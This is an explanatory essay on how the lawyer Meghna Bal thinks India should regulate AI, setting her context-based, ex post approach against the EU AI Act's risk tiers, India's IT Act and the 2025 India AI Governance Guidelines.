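# Meghna Bal on how India should govern AI, compared with the EU AI Act

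## Meghna Bal and two ways to regulate AI

Meghna Bal is an Indian lawyer and technology policy researcher who directs the Esya Centre, a think tank in New Delhi. She argues that India should govern artificial intelligence (AI) with adaptive rules that fit the setting where a system is used, and she opposes blanket requirements that companies get state permission first. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, instead covers AI in every sector through a single statute. India has no equivalent, but S Krishnan, the top official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), said in July 2026 that the time had probably come to look at one, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

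Bal came to AI policy partly through industry. According to IIC's *Meghna Bal*, a profile from a communications policy forum, she worked on legal and policy strategy at the Walt Disney Company after setting up and leading the India office of Consensys, a blockchain company. An older profile, New America's *Meghna Bal*, also lists a junior fellowship at the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank, and research interests including competition, telecoms and copyright.

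She also writes columns for the general reader, and the news site ThePrint had published 15 of them by December 2025, according to its *Posts by Meghna Bal*. In July 2022 she warned India against blindly copying the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, and in March 2024 she objected to a similar Indian bill as too blunt. But she welcomed the Telecommunications Bill of 2023 as fit for the digital age, and in the same year she wanted the state to pay for the detection of manipulated videos. These summaries rest on headlines, which editors often write, so they are weak evidence of her arguments. Still, the list suggests that she does not oppose legislation as such. It includes no column on the EU AI Act, and her two 2025 essays on Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, do not discuss the Act either, so any contrast between her position and the Act is an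 inference from her reasoning.

ThePrint also lists Bal as an adviser to Koan Advisory Group, a technology policy consulting firm in New Delhi. One of Koan's partners, Vivan Sharan, advises Fortune 500 companies, international organisations and governments, and sits on Esya's board, according to insig.in's *Vivan Sharan*. None of these profiles lists Esya's funders, and this overlap in personnel does not show that Koan or its clients pay for Esya's research.

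### Which regulator, and when

A bank might use software to score home loan applications. Under a **horizontal law**, one statute sets duties for that software and also for a hospital's diagnostic tool or a school's admissions system. Under **sectoral regulation**, the banking regulator uses its existing powers to make rules for loan software, and the medical regulator deals with the hospital. India's telecom regulator took the sectoral approach on 30 October 2026, when it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. In *TRAI & AI*, Rai (2026) discusses the guidelines as a roadmap for AI governance.

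Regulation can also differ in when it applies. **Ex ante rules** would make the bank or its supplier test and document the software before it scores any applicants. With **ex post review**, the bank uses the software first, and a court or regulator examines the facts if a rejected applicant complains.

Whether regulation is horizontal or sectoral is a separate choice from whether it is ex ante or ex post, though people often assume that horizontal rules are ex ante and sectoral rules are ex post. Drug approval is sectoral and strictly ex ante, while general consumer protection law applies across sectors and is mostly enforced after a complaint.

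The timing of regulation matters mostly because it affects what the regulator knows. Before release, a regulator has to guess which products will hurt people, and makers of harmless products must also pay to comply. After a harm, the facts are available, but somebody has to notice them. A rejected loan applicant may never learn that software scored them, let alone that the score was skewed, and so may never complain.

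### How the EU AI Act works

EU lawmakers describe the Act as "horizontal rules for AI systems" in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act mostly sorts systems by what people use them for.

**Prohibited uses** are at the top. Article 5 bans, among other things, social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and (with medical and safety exceptions) software that infers emotions at work or in schools. The Omnibus added AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In the text that the Council of the EU (2026) published, a company may not market a system if its purpose is to produce such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such output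 is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to produce such material.

**High-risk uses** carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I of the Act), or if it serves a purpose on a list that includes employment, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Annex III). The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that use in one of the Annex III fields does not by itself make a system high-risk. A provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

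The next category of AI systems has **transparency duties** under Article 50. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and synthetic audio, images, video and text should carry a machine-readable mark. Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, counts as **minimal risk** and has almost no specific duties. Companies that supply or use any kind of AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, but since the Omnibus they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

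The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and underlie chatbots. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

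Most duties fall on either a **provider** or a **deployer**. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. It can have its offices anywhere, so an Indian start-up that sells its own AI system in Germany is a provider. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* reproduces the definition of a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A deployer that puts its own brand on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's duties.

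Fines for prohibited practices can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Most other breaches carry fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3%, and misleading the authorities up to EUR 7.5 million or 1%, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. For small companies, the lower of the two figures applies. The Commission itself can fine developers of general-purpose models up to EUR 15 million or 3%, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

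National authorities do much of the enforcement, but the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI that is part of a very large online platform. Grok appears to fit both descriptions.

Some of these rules are not yet binding. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Omnibus into account.

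| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August |
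| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have started on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed both sets of duties because the technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national bodies that oversee and certify companies, and the resulting burden was "heavier than expected". This is a drawback of writing detailed ex ante rules before the standards and bodies needed to apply them exist. The later start leaves people without the high-risk safeguards for longer, although the lawmakers maintained that the changes would not lower the level of protection.

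The Omnibus also moved the Act slightly towards sectoral regulation, though it remains horizontal overall. AI in machinery now falls mainly under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add AI requirements by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission may lift particular duties where existing product law gives equal protection.

### Two systems under the Act

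A customer service bot that answers questions about late orders and refunds on a food-delivery app belongs to the transparency tier. The provider must design it so that customers learn they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious. EM Law (2026) lists customer service chatbots among the systems this duty covers and notes that the duty falls on providers, not deployers. If the delivery company bought the bot from a vendor and runs it under the vendor's name, the vendor is responsible for the notice. If the company had the bot built and launched it under its own brand, the company is the provider. If the bot generates its own text, that text may also need machine-readable marking. But nobody has to formally assess the bot, register it or keep its logs for a regulator.

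The second system reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III expressly lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, and the exemption for low-risk systems is unlikely to help, because it is never open to a system that profiles people. The provider has to do a good deal before the first sale:

- run a risk management process and check the training data for quality and bias;
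- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and human oversight;
- put the tool through a conformity assessment, sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the tool, duties that Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from Article 16.

Providers of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, checking their own work against the Act's requirements, and no official approves the product. Bal objects to blanket permission requirements, but the EU's rules for these tools do not require a licence, although they are demanding and apply before a tool reaches the market.

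The employer that uses the tool is the deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists its duties. The employer must follow the instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it also uses such a system on existing staff, it must tell them and their representatives beforehand. A rejected candidate may complain to the authorities and, where the decision has significant effects, ask the employer to explain the tool's role. The Act therefore provides ex post remedies as well, and the duty to inform applicants makes these usable because people can't challenge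 a ranking they don't know about.

In December 2026 the delivery bot already has a binding disclosure duty, while the high-risk duties for the riskier recruitment tool are still a year away. Even then, under the text from the Council of the EU, a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a 2030 deadline. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

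### The Indian law that Bal starts from

India's basic statute for online services is the Information Technology Act 2000, which Parliament wrote with websites and electronic records in mind. It relies on the concept of an **intermediary**, a service that carries or stores other people's content, such as a telecom network, a search engine or a social media platform. A publisher chooses what appears and is legally responsible for it. Someone defamed in a newspaper article can therefore sue the newspaper, but if a user posts the same words on X, the victim would first look to sue the user.

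Section 79 of the Act gives the intermediary this protection, known as **safe harbour**, if it meets certain conditions. The service must either do no more than give access to other people's material, or play no part in starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or altering its contents. It must also exercise due diligence under the government's rules and remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" to mean a court order or a government notification. The judges reasoned that companies such as Google would otherwise have to decide for themselves which of millions of removal requests were legitimate.

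The due diligence conditions are in the IT Rules 2021. Platforms must publish their terms of use, appoint someone to handle complaints and act on official removal orders. A platform that fails in these duties can lose safe harbour. The rules also contain a separate code of ethics for online news publishers and streaming services. In February 2026 the government added a definition of synthetic content and cut the time for removing material flagged by a court or competent authority from 36 hours to three, as The Pioneer reported.

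These rules are subject to the Constitution. Article 19(1)(a) guarantees citizens freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) lets the state impose reasonable restrictions, by law, on a closed list of grounds: the sovereignty and integrity of India, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, decency or morality, contempt of court, defamation, and incitement to an offence. Neither falsehood nor offensiveness is on the list. Courts have enforced these limits. In *Shreya Singhal* the Supreme Court struck down section 66A of the IT Act, which had made "grossly offensive" messages a crime, and in 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment to the IT Rules that let a government unit label online statements about the government's business as false.

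Under this body of law, a company generally needs no approval to launch an online service, and its liability depends largely on how it responds to a complaint or an order. MeitY's advisory of March 2024 departed sharply from this approach by telling platforms to get permission before deploying certain AI models.

Chatbots fit the scheme badly because Section 79 protects a service from liability for third-party information, whereas the company's own model writes a chatbot's answers. In a 2025 column, Bal observed that Grok would give answers that other AI systems typically refuse to give, and that it seemed to mirror the user's tone (Bal, 2025). If she is right, the user who provoked an offensive reply and the company that built a model that would write it share responsibility, and the distinction between intermediary and publisher does not determine how to divide the blame.

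## Why Bal wants rules fitted to context

In March 2025 Grok's replies to questions about Indian political leaders caused an uproar in India. MeitY said it was in talks with X about how the chatbot produced its answers and what data it had been trained on. Bal discussed Grok that month in *Grok & The Future of AI Regulations* (2025), a video interview with Rajesh Mahapatra, a former editor of the news agency PTI. A week later she published two essays. *Grok* (2025), published on 7 April, dealt mainly with when to regulate. *AI regulation gets trickier with Grok. India needs adaptive, not reactionary policies*, published in ThePrint the next day, went further into Indian law. In both, she wanted India to judge disputes over chatbot output largely on their facts and to fit any duties to the setting in which people use a system.

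### Joint authorship

Bal starts by asking who controls a text. In her view, a chatbot company has less control than a publisher but more than a social media platform. It can train its model to refuse some requests, but the user chooses what to ask, and the answer depends on both the training and the request. She infers that neither a publisher's full liability nor a social media platform's protection as an intermediary suits a chatbot company, and that platforms, developers and users should share responsibility.

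X is a hard case because in 2025 its users could call on two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity. If both replied to a public post with the same false accusation against a politician, X would struggle to present Grok's answer as an outsider's words, because X's parent company, xAI, designed Grok. X would have a better claim that it merely carried Perplexity's answer, since Perplexity belongs to an unrelated company. Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules also requires intermediaries to take reasonable steps to keep users from sharing certain prohibited content. Bal raised three questions in ThePrint but left them open: whether Grok is part of X's intermediary service, whether it must therefore refuse queries that conflict with those content rules, and whether the answer would differ for Perplexity.

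The politician suffers the same injury from either bot, so it would be odd if the remedy depended on who owns the bot. Under the EU AI Act, xAI would be the provider of Grok, and Perplexity the provider of its own bot. That determines who must comply with the Act, but the Act has no rule on who compensates a person whom a chatbot defames.

Joint authorship is a good reason to rethink liability, but Bal needs a further reason to prefer ex post review. Drivers and carmakers both affect road safety, yet governments set standards for cars before sale and courts still divide the blame after a crash.

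### Context and intent

Bal wants rules fitted to context because the same words can be lawful or unlawful depending on how someone uses them. She sees nothing unlawful in a historian asking a chatbot for examples of hate speech for a book on the subject. If another user gets the same list and spreads it in public to incite violence, she thinks the law should treat it quite differently. She makes the same point in her other essay, using the example of hate speech in a novel or screenplay.

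The chatbot's output could be identical in both cases, and the company usually can't see what happens to it afterwards. A rule written in advance about output would therefore either block the historian or let the inciter through. A court hearing the case later knows who posted the words, where, and to whom. This is why Bal thinks ex post evaluation, often by courts, "might be a more suitable approach in many situations".

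Bal finds support in the Constitution, which she reads as requiring a competent court to decide whether a text falls under one of the grounds in Article 19(2). She also cites a March 2025 Supreme Court ruling, which she interprets to mean that the government has no duty to restrict speech just because it could offend the majority. On that view, Grok's rudeness about politicians was not in itself a reason for the state to act.

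This argument is strongest against rules on what a chatbot may say, though even there it has exceptions. Sexual images of children are unlawful in practically any context, so lawmakers can fairly easily write an ex ante rule against systems that produce them, as the EU did in 2026. The argument is weaker against rules on how a company builds and runs its product, because a regulator can require testing, record-keeping and a complaints desk without judging any output in advance. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk systems are of this kind.

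It also has little bearing on AI that does not produce speech. If a recruitment tool marks women down, the rejected candidates are wronged just as much whatever the employer intended. Bal was writing about generative AI, so these essays alone don't make the case against ex ante rules for credit scoring or recruitment software.

### Users who defeat safeguards

Developers train their systems to refuse certain requests. In Bal's example, ChatGPT would not recreate images of celebrities because doing so could violate their personality rights (a person's rights over the use of their name and likeness). Skilled users can still trick a system into producing what its developer tried to block. Developers find such attacks hard to foresee, so Bal suggests in ThePrint that the law might give them a safe harbour in these cases. Otherwise, she warns in her other essay, India could end up with "nuisance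 laws" that punish companies even when users set out to get a harmful answer.

She does not spell out the conditions. Going by Section 79 of the IT Act, a company might keep its protection if it had built reasonable safeguards, acted on official orders and fixed weaknesses once it knew of them. The details matter most to third parties, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake image. She did not write the prompt, and she is harmed even if the user tricked the system. If the company has a safe harbour, she can sue only the user, who may be anonymous or have no money.

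Much depends on how hard the user had to work to get the unlawful output. Bal's reasoning would excuse a developer whose system was defeated by a sophisticated attack that a careful developer could not have expected. It would not excuse a company whose system produced unlawful images for anyone who asked. The January 2026 episode, in which Grok users made sexualised images of real people, is therefore a harder test for her position than the 2025 dispute over rude replies. The EU's new ban on such systems makes a similar distinction by considering whether a system has adequate safeguards.

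### The March 2024 advisory

Bal's main example of bad AI regulation is the March 2024 advisory. The government had earlier sent mixed signals about regulating AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, but around the same time MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Little followed for almost a year. Then, after a row over Google's Gemini chatbot, MeitY issued the advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024).

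MeitY told all intermediaries and platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested / unreliable" AI model, software or algorithm, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2024). They also had to label such models, according to *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* by JSA, another law firm, and make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination. These requirements took effect immediately.

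ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, reported that start-ups had warned the requirement could end their ventures early and favour large firms that can afford heavy compliance. The minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar then wrote on a personal X account that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups. This made things less clear because the official text had no such limit. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that the advisory also did not define terms such as "untested". On 15 March MeitY replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still relied on the due diligence duties in the IT Rules.

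Bal had objected on 6 March, while the requirement still stood. According to the summary in ThePrint's *2024 MeitY Advisory*, her essay argued that the advisory went "well beyond the scope of the IT rules" by seemingly creating a mandate to govern AI, and that its validity was therefore in question. The ministry can remind platforms of their due diligence duties, but on this view it cannot use a notice to add a licence requirement that appears in neither the Act nor the Rules.

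Like Bal, Sinha (2024) raised doubts about the advisory's scope and legal validity on the same day, in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. The following week, Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) questioned whether the liability rules for intermediaries cover AI platforms. If they do not, a chatbot company would have no safe harbour for MeitY to threaten to remove. This would weaken the ministry's order, but it would also leave developers exposed to liability.

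Her second objection was that the requirement was too broad. Generative AI is inherently unpredictable, so every model is "unreliable" in some sense, and officials would have had no workable way to tell which ones needed permission. In ThePrint she pointed out that the rule would have covered even the customer care bots on food delivery apps. This is a good argument against licensing everything, but not against a law that grades duties by risk, as the EU AI Act does. The Act mainly requires that users of such a bot be told it is a machine.

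Bal mistakenly wrote in that essay that MeitY issued the advisory with the licensing regime in 2023. The ministry did send platforms an advisory in December 2023, but it concerned deepfakes and prohibited content. The permission requirement first appeared on 1 March 2024. The essay she published a day before that one gives the correct year.

The episode supports Bal's case against a blanket permission requirement, since MeitY dropped it after two weeks. It is weaker evidence about AI statutes, because Parliament could consult on a bill, define its terms and give a regulator clear powers. MeitY did none of this before issuing its notice.

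### The burden on small firms

Bal also warns against "homogenising" AI regulation, because systems differ in how they work and where people use them, and policymakers tend to write rules with a few famous companies in mind. Small firms then have to follow rules that suit a company with a large legal department. In April 2025 she had little evidence for this. She mentioned that the government had received 200 applications from AI start-ups. That suggests India has many small AI firms, but it doesn't show what a given rule would cost them.

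The following February, in *India's Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home* (Bal, 2026), she reported an Esya survey of 162 Indian AI companies about the country's data protection law. Section 3 of that law exempts publicly available personal data only if the person concerned made it public or a legal duty required its disclosure. A developer that trains on scraped data would have to check that every item meets one of these conditions.

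| What the companies told Esya | Share |
|---|---|
| Verifying where public personal data came from is challenging to some degree | Nearly four in five |
| It is extremely difficult or nearly impossible | Over a third |
| Compliance would take a significant share of turnover | 85% |
| They would defer or scale down investment in AI systems, data infrastructure and analytics | Three in four |

These are forecasts by companies that would gain from a looser rule, and the survey comes from Bal's own think tank, so the exact shares deserve some caution. The survey also concerns data protection, not AI licensing. Still, it is the most direct evidence Bal has offered for her claim about small firms, and the practical difficulty is real because scraped data rarely comes with a record of who first published it and why.

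The survey also points to a problem for her wider position. Section 3 is already a rule fitted to context, because the exemption depends on how each piece of data became public, and this is what makes it so expensive to follow. A uniform exemption for all public data would be much cheaper for start-ups, though it would protect people less. Rules that depend on context can be fairer in each case but cost small firms more, and Bal does not say in her essays how India should weigh that fairness against the cost.

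Her criticism of a plan for AI and copyright also raises doubts about the state's capacity. In December 2025 a government committee proposed that AI developers pay royalties to a central body, which would distribute them to creators. Bal attacked the plan in The Indian Express that month. Takshashila Institution's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026) cites her point that Indian welfare boards have a poor record of paying out what they collect, with a labour welfare fund of 5,200 crore rupees (52 billion) as the example. Her doubt about ambitious schemes is reasonable, but ex post review also needs capable public institutions, and Indian courts are slow.

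### Borrowing European law

Two of Bal's earlier essays, on competition law rather than AI, show how she judges European models. Both appeared in a series that ThePrint ran with Koan Advisory, where she was then a consultant.

In *Big isn't always bad*, published in ThePrint in July 2022, Bal argued that the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses a European problem. European lawmakers mostly wanted to restrain large technology companies, she wrote, while India has several contests at once: hotels against Airbnb and Oyo, neighbourhood grocers against delivery apps, and start-ups against conglomerates such as Tata and Reliance. She added that the EU was combining its restrictions with help for young companies, such as easier stock market listings, while India had mostly imposed penalties and taxes. She advised India to build up its own digital market "before replicating templates such as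 the DMA", which leaves room for borrowing later.

The other essay, *The Draft Digital Competition Bill 2024 wields a sledgehammer*, came out in ThePrint in March 2024, less than two weeks after her objection to the AI advisory. The Indian bill would have imposed ex ante rules on platforms that met certain financial criteria and had at least ten million customers or 10,000 business users. Under one clause, a food delivery app would have had to let restaurants send customers to their own websites. Bal argued that restaurants could then find customers through the app without paying its fees, which could put the app out of business. She preferred the existing system, in which the Competition Commission acts after a company has misbehaved.

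The bill's supporters were also concerned about small firms. ProMarket's *Assessing India's Ex Ante Framework for Competition in Digital Markets* (2024) says that large technology companies' greater bargaining power put Indian start-ups at a disadvantage, and that some had complained to the Commission. After studying problems such as exclusive contracts and discount policies, the Commission could only recommend self-regulation. Ex ante rules can therefore protect some small firms, even if they burden those that have to obey them. Bal's AI essays consider only the burden, but rules may also protect small firms in AI, where many Indian start-ups build on models from much larger companies and might welcome a legal right to information about those models.

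The 2024 essay also makes an objection that is awkward for her case on AI. The bill would have let a platform keep a restriction that was "integral" to its business, with the Commission deciding what counted as integral. Bal complained that this left the fate of many Indian platforms uncertain. Yet she recommends deciding chatbot cases on their individual facts, and a start-up waiting for a court to rule on its chatbot would face similar uncertainty.

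### Remedies and the duties Bal accepts

Bal cites an Air Canada case to show that existing law can deal with a chatbot's mistakes. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and the airline had to pay for the customer's loss. Bal does not suggest that the customer had tried to trick the chatbot. Ex post review suits such a case because the customer knew about the mistake, could show the loss and knew whom to blame. Bal infers that platforms hosting AI tools might be liable for the information those tools give people. But Air Canada was dealing with its own customer about its own service, while on X the victim may be somebody who never used the chatbot.

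A person whom Grok falsely accuses would have a harder time in India. She must first discover the reply and identify who prompted it, then choose between suing the user, X and xAI. Bal herself calls the legal position a "gray area". The India AI Governance Guidelines (the Guidelines), a non-binding framework that MeitY released in November 2025, left the classification and liability of AI systems for further deliberation, according to EY's *AI governance guidelines*. The first claimants would have to pay for the test cases. If they win a removal order, the platform must act within three hours, but compensation could take years and cannot undo harm such as a riot that a chatbot's text helped to start.

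Other people, such as loan applicants who do not know that software scored them, never complain. In *From Brussels to New Delhi*, Giridhar and Singh warn that people subject to AI systems can be left without recourse. They want standards on transparency, explainability and accuracy for all AI models.

Some people who worry about overregulation are also dissatisfied with the present arrangement. A June article on SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher's site, argued that users get no recourse for damages while companies struggle to comply with the 2026 amendments to the IT Rules. It called for clear boundaries for developing and selling AI. Bal also wants to spare companies needless costs, but if courts set the boundaries one case at a time, companies will have to wait for that clarity.

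Bal accepts some duties. She names due diligence as an alternative to treating chatbots as publishers, and she wants guidelines that suit different uses and are "proportionate to the risk at hand". In her 2026 essay she also proposed trust labels to show that a product meets privacy, sustainability and safety requirements. Due diligence in the IT Rules includes steps that a platform must take before anyone complains, such as publishing its terms of use, so a similar system for chatbots would contain ex ante rules. The EU AI Act's tiers are also based on proportionality to risk. On these points she is closer to the Act than her criticism of one-size-fits-all rules might suggest.

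Her essays don't specify which uses would carry which duties, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that ignored its duties. The EU has settled these points in detail for recruitment software, at considerable cost to providers. An Indian guideline fitted to recruitment might ask employers to tell applicants that software is ranking them. If the guideline were voluntary, an employer could omit the notice, and a rejected applicant would have no reason to suspect there were grounds to sue.

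## How India's policy compares with Bal's position

In November 2025, seven months after Bal's essays on Grok, MeitY released the Guidelines. They are India's fullest statement of **light-touch regulation**, in which a government relies on existing law and voluntary measures and adds few binding duties. During 2026, the government moved towards binding rules. Bal is not known to have commented on the Guidelines or this later shift, so this section compares them with the criteria in her essays: whether a rule fits the context, whether it is proportionate to the risk, and whether a small firm can bear it.

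### The Guidelines

A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote the Guidelines after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven principles, called sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Under the third, the committee would put responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. Its recommendations fall under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions.

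The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing statutes could deal with many of the risks. For instance, the IT Act and the criminal code already apply to using a deepfake to impersonate someone. But the committee also saw gaps. A model that analyses radiology images could be misused to find out a foetus's sex from prenatal scans, which Indian law forbids. The same model might lawfully be used to look for a tumour, which supports Bal's view that legality depends on use. Yet Parliament wrote this prohibition in advance, so lawmakers can fit a rule to its context without waiting for a harm.

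The committee's position on licensing was close to Bal's. It advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", which rules out anything like the March 2024 advisory as a default. The exception is loose because the committee did not say what would make a licence necessary. The committee also wanted India to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology, through each sector's regulator, and to expect more of high-risk systems in health or finance than of low-risk ones.

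The Guidelines also propose graded liability, which would depend on what a company does, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took. This resembles Bal's idea of shared responsibility. However, the committee doubted that Section 79 protects many systems that generate or modify content, and it wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to clarify this. It also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies could test new products with some legal immunity if they published what they had tested and what risks they had observed. Bal suggested a safe harbour for developers without requiring them to publish this information.

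A new AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy and set its overall direction, and a new Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise it. Sectoral regulators would keep their enforcement powers. A national database would collect reports of AI incidents from companies, public bodies and individuals, and companies could report their own failures without the threat of penalties. The database would suit Bal's preference for judging AI on evidence of actual harm, though it would miss any harm that nobody notices.

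Most of what the committee asks of companies is voluntary: transparency reports, complaints channels, and codes on matters such as privacy and fairness. The researcher Urvashi Aneja has criticised the Guidelines because they lack an explanation of how their aims will be met. The action plan supports this criticism, since it sorts tasks into short, medium and long term without giving deadlines or budgets. The Guidelines also set no test that a system must pass to satisfy the fairness principle. In a February explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's press office, PIB, acknowledges that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that users often have no effective way to complain. The explainer still listed creating the two coordinating bodies as a recommendation.

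The law firm White & Case notes that high-level wording keeps AI rules usable for longer but leaves businesses unsure how regulators will interpret them. The committee also addressed its advice to anyone who develops or deploys AI, so even a three-person start-up is supposed to publish a transparency report. For now, the start-up can ignore this with little consequence. But the committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. If that happens and the government doesn't exempt small firms, Bal's worry about the burden on them would apply.

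### Loan software under the Reserve Bank

Finance is one example of sectoral regulation in practice. In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, published a framework for responsible AI in the sector, known as FREE-AI. Ravindran's committee adapted its own seven principles from that framework.

Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a group of loan applicants because its training data included few people like them. Under the FREE-AI principles, the bank should have tested for this bias, kept a human able to overrule the score, and been able to explain the result. The RBI's committee also called for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off errors. This is proportionate if the bank took reasonable care, and it gives banks a reason to admit mistakes. However, one software fault can affect thousands of applicants, and leniency towards the bank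 does not help those it wrongly rejected. Ravindran's committee noted the idea of leniency but added that the rule of law was paramount.

A committee's recommendations bind a bank only if the RBI writes them into its own directions. Banks must already follow the RBI's rules on technology, cybersecurity and risk management, which PIB lists among India's current safeguards, as well as general law such as consumer protection. By contrast, the EU AI Act itself classes credit scoring as high-risk.

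The Indian arrangement does well by Bal's first criterion, because a banking supervisor understands loans better than a general AI regulator would. It works less well for products that fall outside every regulator's sector. The committee's list of sectoral regulators covers banking, securities, insurance, telecoms and health, but includes none for recruitment software.

### Computing power and deepfake detection

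The state is also trying to build up Indian AI, as Bal had urged before she wrote about Grok. In a February 2023 column for ThePrint, *India's place in AI race is tied to supercomputers*, she argued that India lacked computing power, not data. No Indian supercomputer was then in the world's top 100. Research institutions were the main users of the country's machines, and she reported that experts doubted these institutions could commercialise the technology. She suggested giving private companies incentives to get more involved.

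The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees (104 billion) over five years, took this approach. The plan was to provide more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, through a partnership with private companies. Kumar (2024), in *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy*, called this a departure from past practice. Private providers such as Yotta supply computing capacity, and start-ups and researchers get access at subsidised rates. There is no evidence that Bal's column influenced the design, but the result is close to what she wanted.

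The Guidelines and PIB's explainer give the following figures. AIKosh is the Mission's platform for sharing data and models.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 38,231 | Over 38,000 (target: 100,000) |
| Datasets on AIKosh | 1,500 | Over 9,500 |
| AI models on AIKosh | 217 | 273 |

The GPU count is well above the original plan, but it hardly changed in those six months, while the number of datasets grew more than sixfold. If Bal was right in 2023, progress has been fastest in datasets, where India needed it least, although adding a dataset is far cheaper than buying chips. The chips also come from abroad, a dependence ThePrint has described as a strategic weakness.

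Public institutions have done better than Bal's column might have led readers to expect. Within months of the column, Airawat, a supercomputer at a government computing centre in Pune, ranked 75th in the world, according to Computer Weekly. By March 2025 the state's older supercomputing programme had installed 34 machines in universities and research bodies, up from 15 when Bal wrote, and PIB reported overall utilisation above 85%. That figure does not measure commercial success, which was her main concern.

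In 2023 Bal cited Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, as evidence that training data was plentiful. The companies in her 2026 survey were worried about the legal status of this kind of material, which complicates her point because plentiful data can still be expensive to use lawfully.

For small firms, subsidised computing may matter more than any exemption from paperwork. The committee also proposed tax rebates, loans and ready-made AI toolkits for small businesses. The Mission supports home-grown models more selectively. In its first phase it backed four start-ups and covered up to a quarter of their computing costs, with 60% of the support in the form of equity. The state therefore has a financial interest in companies whose products it may later have to regulate.

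The Mission's AI Safety Institute is meant to test systems for risks, draft standards, train officials and advise regulators. The committee did not propose that it approve products or punish companies, so it could help regulators write rules that fit each use without becoming the licensing authority that Bal opposes. Whether it can do this depends largely on its staff and funding, and in February 2026 PIB was still repeating the committee's call to give it adequate resources.

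The committee also made deepfake detection tools a short-term priority. Bal had called for the state to fund such tools in her September 2023 column for ThePrint. Detection fits her general approach because it lets people make videos without asking permission first. But a detector is useful only once a fake exists, and by then the person in it may already have been harmed.

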